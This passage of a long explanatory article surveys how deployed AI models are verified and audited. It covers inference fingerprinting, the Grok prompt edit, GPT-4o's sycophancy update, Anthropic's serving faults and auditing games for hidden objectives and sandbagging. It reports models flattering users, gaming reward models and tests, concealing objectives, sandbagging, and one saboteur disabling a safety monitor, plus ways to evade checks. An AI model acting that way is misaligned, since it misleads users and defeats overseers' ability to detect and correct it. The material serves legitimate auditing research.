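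A checker therefore has to tell rounding noise from a real difference. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the model's activations. While the model generates text, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. The method uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. A verifier who has the weights runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and checks that the resulting values nearly match the recorded ones.

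Honest runs on different chips and software disagreed on the rough size of at most 28 of the 128 values, and the researchers set the limit at 38. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos made at least 67 values disagree, and swapping in a different model changed nearly all of them. The researchers report 100% accuracy, but they chose the limits after looking at these same error figures, so the result is weaker evidence than a perfect score on fresh data. They expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt changes to be much harder to catch.

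A provider can cheat this check by having a cheap model write the answer and then running the text through the expensive model to get the right activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching fingerprint shows only that the expensive model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

The paper's main method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking how the model chose its words. Much serving software picks each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the random sequence. A verifier who has the seed and the weights can recompute the totals and see which token should have been picked. Suppose the verifier gets 7.31 for "river" and 7.29 for "stream", but the provider's answer contains "stream". Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.02, but a difference of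 3 would point to another model or other settings. The method averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with that from trusted runs.

In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The method detected quantization to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and on one model the method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the trusted runs came from several kinds of chip.

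Anyone can use the method today on open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random noise and the need for a seed. A dishonest provider could evade this check by serving the right model only at temperature zero. The main obstacle for closed models is that the verifier needs the weights, so OpenAI could check its own servers this way but its customers could not.

Cryptography offers a way around this in principle. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the weights, but the method is currently far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, an existing system, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model and another 18 days to check the proof. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a related audit that would need less computation and also keep the weights confidential.

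None of these checks covers a whole product by itself. The verifier needs the full text that went into the model, so the check works well when a customer writes the entire prompt and expects no additions. It doesn't work on a chatbot with a secret system prompt unless the company shares that prompt. It also doesn't show why a filter blocked a request, because the model may have written nothing to check.

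### Publishing the prompt: Grok in 2025

xAI has disclosed one of the missing parts. Early on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person responsible had got around xAI's review process. The company promised stricter checks and a team to watch for such incidents around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

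The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) confirms that the prompts did appear on GitHub. Outsiders can now read instructions that most companies keep secret and compare one version with the next. They still can't verify that Grok is using the published prompt. Someone who can bypass review and edit the live prompt, as happened in the May incident, might leave the public copy untouched. Publication is therefore better suited to exposing the company's deliberate changes than to catching unauthorized ones like the edit that led xAI to publish the prompts. It also leaves out the weights, filters and routing.

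### Three triggers for disclosure

A company willing to disclose changes still needs to know which ones to report. Rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without giving a threshold. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each of which creates its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark or in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
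| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The invented assistant from the opening section would have set off the component trigger in February, March and April. March's rise in refusals of harmless medical questions might also have set off the capability trigger, depending on the threshold. Abraham and Bucknall give their thresholds only as illustrations. They leave open how much drift should count and which behaviours matter most, though these choices would decide most disputes.

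The Silent Updates Scorecard also acknowledges that companies could avoid setting off the triggers by keeping answers to known test prompts steady while behaviour changes elsewhere. It suggests changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders hold secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

The component trigger is harder to game in this way because it depends on whether the company changed something, not on a score. But outsiders mostly can't see such changes, so the trigger relies on the company to report them. A company also can't report a change it doesn't know about, and xAI presumably didn't know about its change in the first hours of May 14. If companies adjust their prompts and routing every week, the trigger would also produce a great many reports, and somebody would have to work out which changes need a new test.

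### A fairness audit repeated a year later

Customers who rely on an old evaluation bear much of the harm when nothing links it to the model being served. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, November 2026) tested how well this kind of evidence lasts. The study had language models act as a venture capital fund. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name, to suggest gender and origin, and the founder's university, which was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country.

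Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all. By the second round, only one of the four original models, a pinned snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way. The average premium it gave founders from elite universities had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966. A premium for French names, about 0.3 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared.

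Taken together, the nine bias effects that Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But no single change was statistically reliable once Facchini corrected for testing nine effects and treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. The 2025 software also didn't record which model had answered, so Facchini has to rely on the code that sent the requests to identify the model.

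The bias was more persistent than the specific audit results. All sixteen runs on the original pitch, across models from five companies, favoured founders from elite universities. However, the form of the bias could change when a company replaced a model. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more on average, while its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap between the two groups in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have missed this and reported an improvement.

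Facchini also read the companies' documents and found no contract that guarantees a stable model. The stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months and gave three, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but a customer could not have learned of it from the model's response.

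Facchini recommends four routines for organisations that build on other companies' models:

- Pin a fixed version where one exists, and record which model answered each request.
- Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as a reason to repeat the audit.
- Test the decision as well as the amount, because bias can move from one to the other.
- Keep the exact prompt and scoring rules, so that a change in the test can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

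These routines are sensible and take little effort, but they might not have caught the change in GPT-4.1. The customer had already pinned the version, and Facchini found no announcement that would have prompted a new audit. An organisation would also need to rerun at least a small audit on a schedule, and it would help to run the first one several times. Between September and October 2026, the elite premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations under the same model name. With only one repeat, Facchini could not tell whether the model had changed or its results normally vary that much between runs.

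## Two failures that reached users in 2025: GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's serving faults

When an auditor such as Facchini finds that a model's results have changed, usually only the company has the records to show why. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated one of its own failures and published what it found. OpenAI's training had made GPT-4o flatter users, a behaviour that none of its release tests measured. Anthropic hadn't changed its models, but it was serving some of their answers incorrectly. Both accounts come from the companies at fault, although reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

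### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling out an update on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

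OpenAI makes such an update by fine-tuning a base model on good answers and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, popularity with users, and adherence to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

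To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer about a weak business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If it carries only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

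### What OpenAI checked before the launch

The New York Times reconstructed the decision to launch from interviews with employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers built many candidates for the update and that the winner came to be known internally as HH. Together with OpenAI's account, their article gives this picture of the checks:

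| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |
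| Live comparison | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with people trying to misuse the model, and ordinary users who receive flattery aren't misusing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so a test was feasible.

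In a live comparison, or A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small, random group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference between the groups is probably due to the update. OpenAI's test was therefore reasonable evidence that people liked HH, at least over a short period. It was weaker evidence that HH was better for them, because OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for earning good ratings and then counted good ratings among the test's measures. A model that had learned to earn good ratings by flattery would do well in both training and the test.

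The expert testers' unease was the only evidence against launching. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update because of subjective impressions alone, when the evaluations and the live comparison were both good. It says it launched because the users who had tried the model liked it, and it now calls this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this as a problem of sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if the discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the testers had identified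 the problem correctly, but the company's process gave their concern little weight without a number to support it.

### Rolling back to another flattering version

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than further training does.

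This sequence could mislead an outside investigator. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hacker, claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. Fortune reports that he found differences that might have caused the flattery. But OpenAI attributes the flattery mainly to training, and comparing prompts can't reveal a change in the weights. Some of the differences may also have come from OpenAI's attempts to fix it.

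OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version, but OpenAI had no sycophancy threshold for its replacement to meet.

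As early as March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching users' conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases can't show how much any one update contributed, and HH was in full service for only a few days, but they suggest that the missing criterion mattered for monitoring after release as well as for testing before it.

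OpenAI promised to let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a launch, even if the live comparison looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, offer some versions to volunteers first, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the GPT-4o update, apart from a post by Altman on X, because it expected the effect to be small.

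### From a missing test to a score

OpenAI published sycophancy results for GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early live comparisons, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

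OpenAI also says that it used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. A model can learn to score well with a particular grader while remaining sycophantic, so the offline figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The live figures help because they come from real conversations, but they share some of this weakness if OpenAI used the same kind of grader for them.

OpenAI later extended its criteria to users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an October 3 update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI compared that version with the August 15 one on its baseline safety tests and added new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. Published safety comparisons between two dated versions of a model already in service are rare. OpenAI released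 this one on October 27, more than three weeks after users got the new version.

A new test covers only the behaviour someone has thought to score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the company's next case of this kind, its models' much sillier habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" in the check, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

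The cause took months longer to find. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal for this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to those without. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and also had the habit.

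### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent, and found three separate faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes all the problems to infrastructure, the hardware and software that run the models, and says the company never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

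| Fault | Introduced | Models | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 and 12 |

The first was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens at once, and some short requests went to those servers instead of the regular ones. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, and unintentionally increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

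A user whose first request went to the wrong server was also likely to have later ones sent there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

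The second fault came from a bad configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to improve speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone asking a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

The third fault involved an old workaround in the way Claude's servers choose each token. The servers first discard the unlikely candidates. Claude's probabilities used a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most likely. For instance, 0.4012 and 0.4009 differ in 32 bits, but both round to about 0.4004 in 16 bits. As a result, the servers sometimes discarded the most likely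 token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added the workaround.

In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did so depended on the model's configuration and how many requests the server was handling together. The bug could also appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

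None of these serving faults changed Claude's weights, so a customer who had pinned a snapshot would still have received the faulty answers. A hash of the weights file would have matched throughout.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system, and releases the change to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because, according to Anthropic, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Claude may still reach the right answer after a stray token appears in the middle of a solution, so a test that grades only the final answer would count it as correct, even though a user would see the stray token.

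The faults also made each other harder to diagnose. They produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and most users saw no problem, so the complaints seemed contradictory and no single cause explained them all. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance.

Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't open the conversations that would have shown the faults most clearly. Most users would presumably want to keep this rule, and analysing logs without exposing people's conversations can only partly reduce the delays it causes.

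Ordinary outages are much easier to notice because software can count failed requests. Anthropic's notice *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported elevated errors at 10:34 UTC on November 27, 2026, and the company had deployed a fix by 10:40.

Anthropic's main remedies were evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and continuous evaluation on the systems that serve its customers. It also added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters and promised debugging tools that work with user feedback without weakening privacy. It asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because specific examples had helped it isolate the faults.

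### How a fault disappears in an average

Suppose an assistant answers 90% of test questions correctly, and a new fault ruins its answers to a random 1% of requests. Its expected score falls from 90% to 89.1%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a single score by about 0.95 percentage points and the difference between two runs by about 1.3, so a fall of 0.9 points would look like noise.

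The company would need about 18,000 questions in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the fault spoiled only half of the answers it touched, the number would rise to about 71,000. These figures assume new questions in each run. Reusing the same questions would reduce the noise by an amount that depends on how consistently the model answers them.

Suppose that 10,000 people each send the assistant 100 requests in a day, and the fault ruins about 10,000 of the million answers. If it strikes each request independently, about 63% of these people get at least one bad answer. If the routing is completely sticky, 100 people get only bad answers and the other 9,900 get none. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, the few people complaining would find that almost nobody else could reproduce their problem.

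A narrower measure can detect the fault with far less data. If the ruined answers contain Thai characters and normal answers to English questions almost never do, a check of 1,000 answers should find about ten ruined ones, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finding none. The company could also score each group of servers separately. If the fault comes from one group, that group's score would fall to zero while the overall average barely moved.

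All of this assumes the test questions pass through the faulty part of the system. If the company tests the model on a correctly configured server, the expected score stays at 90% no matter how many questions it asks.

### Different gaps in the testing

HH did well on the kinds of questions OpenAI was already asking, so adding more of them would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI needed a new criterion that covered flattery, and then a threshold for how much was too much. Anthropic's evaluations measured whether Claude's answers were good, which was suitable for detecting the serving faults. But Anthropic needed to run them through the same routes, on the same chips and under the same workloads as its customers, and to break down the results instead of averaging them.

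Anthropic's promise to test continuously in production deals with the first part of that. It might not have been enough on its own in early August, when only one Sonnet 4 request in 125 went to the wrong server. The outside detection methods described earlier would have had similar trouble.

In the system card for GPT-5.5, released in 2026, OpenAI also estimates how often the model would produce forbidden content on prompts that resemble de-identified user traffic. More realistic prompts make the test a better guide to actual use, but they wouldn't have revealed HH's flattery unless someone had also scored the answers for it.

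Aggregate user ratings and usage figures misled OpenAI, while specific examples in user feedback helped Anthropic. The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw HH were also specific. One user had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic published a second postmortem seven months after its first. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) traced a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, and Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20.

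The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence at medium, and Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

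The second was a bug in a cost-saving feature. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. But the software kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

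This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and staff who used the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on April 10. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and the code around it to two of its models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

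The third change, made on April 16, added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

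Much of this also happened in 2025. Three separate changes affected different people at different times, and the complaints looked at first like normal variation. The company's evaluations didn't initially reproduce the problem, and users' examples again helped to find it. In both years, attempts to make the service faster or cheaper caused some of the faults. This time, though, the faults were in the product around the model. Continuous tests of the API, one of the remedies from 2025, could have passed throughout March without running the code that cleared the reasoning.

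The new remedies apply more directly to the product. Anthropic said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. Any change that might reduce intelligence would also go through a trial period and a gradual release. Some customers were not reassured. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted users who felt the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks. One appreciated the postmortem but doubted Anthropic had fixed everything, saying the tool had still been barely usable in the previous few days.

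A company can also miss a fault while it is looking for one, as an inquiry at OpenAI shows. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported on October 31 that the Codex team had found no single large cause. The team blamed a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and smaller faults, and had already made several improvements. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, later described another fault, which he says had been in the product since October 1 and came from a security measure that ran before the main program started. He says that he reported it on January 8, 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and that OpenAI had a fix the next day. This is his own account, but he links to OpenAI's public code and release notes, where others can check the dates.

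## What access to model internals adds: the hidden-objective audit

Any user could see GPT-4o's flattery or the stray Thai words in Claude's answers, but a fault is harder to find if the model has learned to hide it when asked. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have such a fault and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights, and the fourth could only send it messages.

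### How the model got its hidden objective

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. A reward model can have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them at its users' expense. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such biases and trained Claude to cater to them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples: a preference for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish, and a preference for variable names in a style that Python programmers don't normally use.

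Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an open-weight Llama model, with some simplifications. It had three stages:

1. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents that described the biases.
2. They trained it to write answers that exploited the biases, but left out five of them as a test.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

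One of the invented biases was a very low score for any answer admitting that flawed training might have affected the model, so hiding the objective was also a way to pursue it. The Llama model later exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not only a list of habits. After the third stage, it almost never admitted to the objective, even when the questioner already knew about it.

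### What the four teams found

The three teams with the weights also had a sample of the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team failed despite extensive effort. Samuel Marks, one of the paper's lead authors, told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on audits like this.

One successful method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The researchers had trained the model to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this happened in 1.2% of samples in the original experiment, so an auditor who took 100 samples would have had about a 70% chance of seeing it at least once. Asking the model to complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely worked in 11.4% of samples. Neither method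 worked on the Llama version after its third stage of training.

The teams with the weights could also use sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it plays a part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary:

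activations ≈ constant + (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + …

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce the model's activations closely while keeping nearly all feature strengths at zero. Researchers then interpret each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. In the Anthropic audit, researchers found features related to the hidden objective that were active even when the model was answering innocent questions.

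Sheshadri and colleagues looked for something similar with a ready-made autoencoder from Goodfire, an interpretability company. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model added a needless decimal point, recommended a film or quoted a country's population in brackets. But they already knew what the biases were, and in the original Llama the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. They say they don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditor.

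The fourth team had none of this and could only talk to a model trained to conceal its objective. If the team noticed chocolate in a savoury recipe, it had no obvious reason to connect that with needless decimal points elsewhere. But the other teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The training data probably helped a great deal, because the documents from the first stage described the biases in plain words, and training data will rarely describe an accidental fault that way.

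Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were important to success. But Anthropic had also used this puzzle to develop the agent, so the results may not carry over to other audits.

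### A wider test of the tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 altered Llama models. Each was trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. Combining two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training against confession gave four models per behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

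| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

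The three best tools did not use the model's internals. The five that did helped mainly on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they did nearly four points worse than chat alone.

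Some of the internal tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort following these up. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles. The agent did better with a model biased against AI regulation. It found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 when it had features about regulation and governance. With two of the tools that didn't use internals, it found the bias in 15.

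These results weaken the case for access to model internals, but they don't show that an ordinary customer can do without it. The best tools bypass the chat format, and a customer can't do that through a public chat window. All the behaviours were implanted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that success on them may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A stronger agent might also make better use of the internal tools.

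### False alarms

Anthropic's original experiment used a single model, which had a hidden objective, and every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, so neither could measure how often auditors would accuse a harmless model. That rate matters for checks between releases because a company may audit one update after another, and most of them are probably harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included harmless models in a game about sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than the model is able to. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models and another had to decide which were sandbagging. The investigators had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. These were their final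 estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

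At first they got only Oak right, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar had been imitating the mistakes of a real, weaker model, which made its wrong answers look honest. With training they got Cedar and Maple right but switched to the wrong answer on Oak, so they scored two out of five.

The investigators' deception detectors, which read activations, correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models. They also raised false alarms on harmless habits such as double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The most useful method, training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the investigators ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges during the game. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it works better for removing sandbagging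 before a test than for proving that a model was sandbagging. Ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate error rates.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an easier version of the audit, with three saboteurs and two harmless models. The saboteurs had learned to damage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of them made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and an Anthropic researcher who does this job in the company's real audits reviewed the results. He correctly classified all five models within two hours, without examining their internals.

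Petri's summary and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging hid them, as it can hide a rare serving fault. The saboteurs also stood out less because the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the individual conversations with the most worrying scores.

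### Comparing two versions of a model

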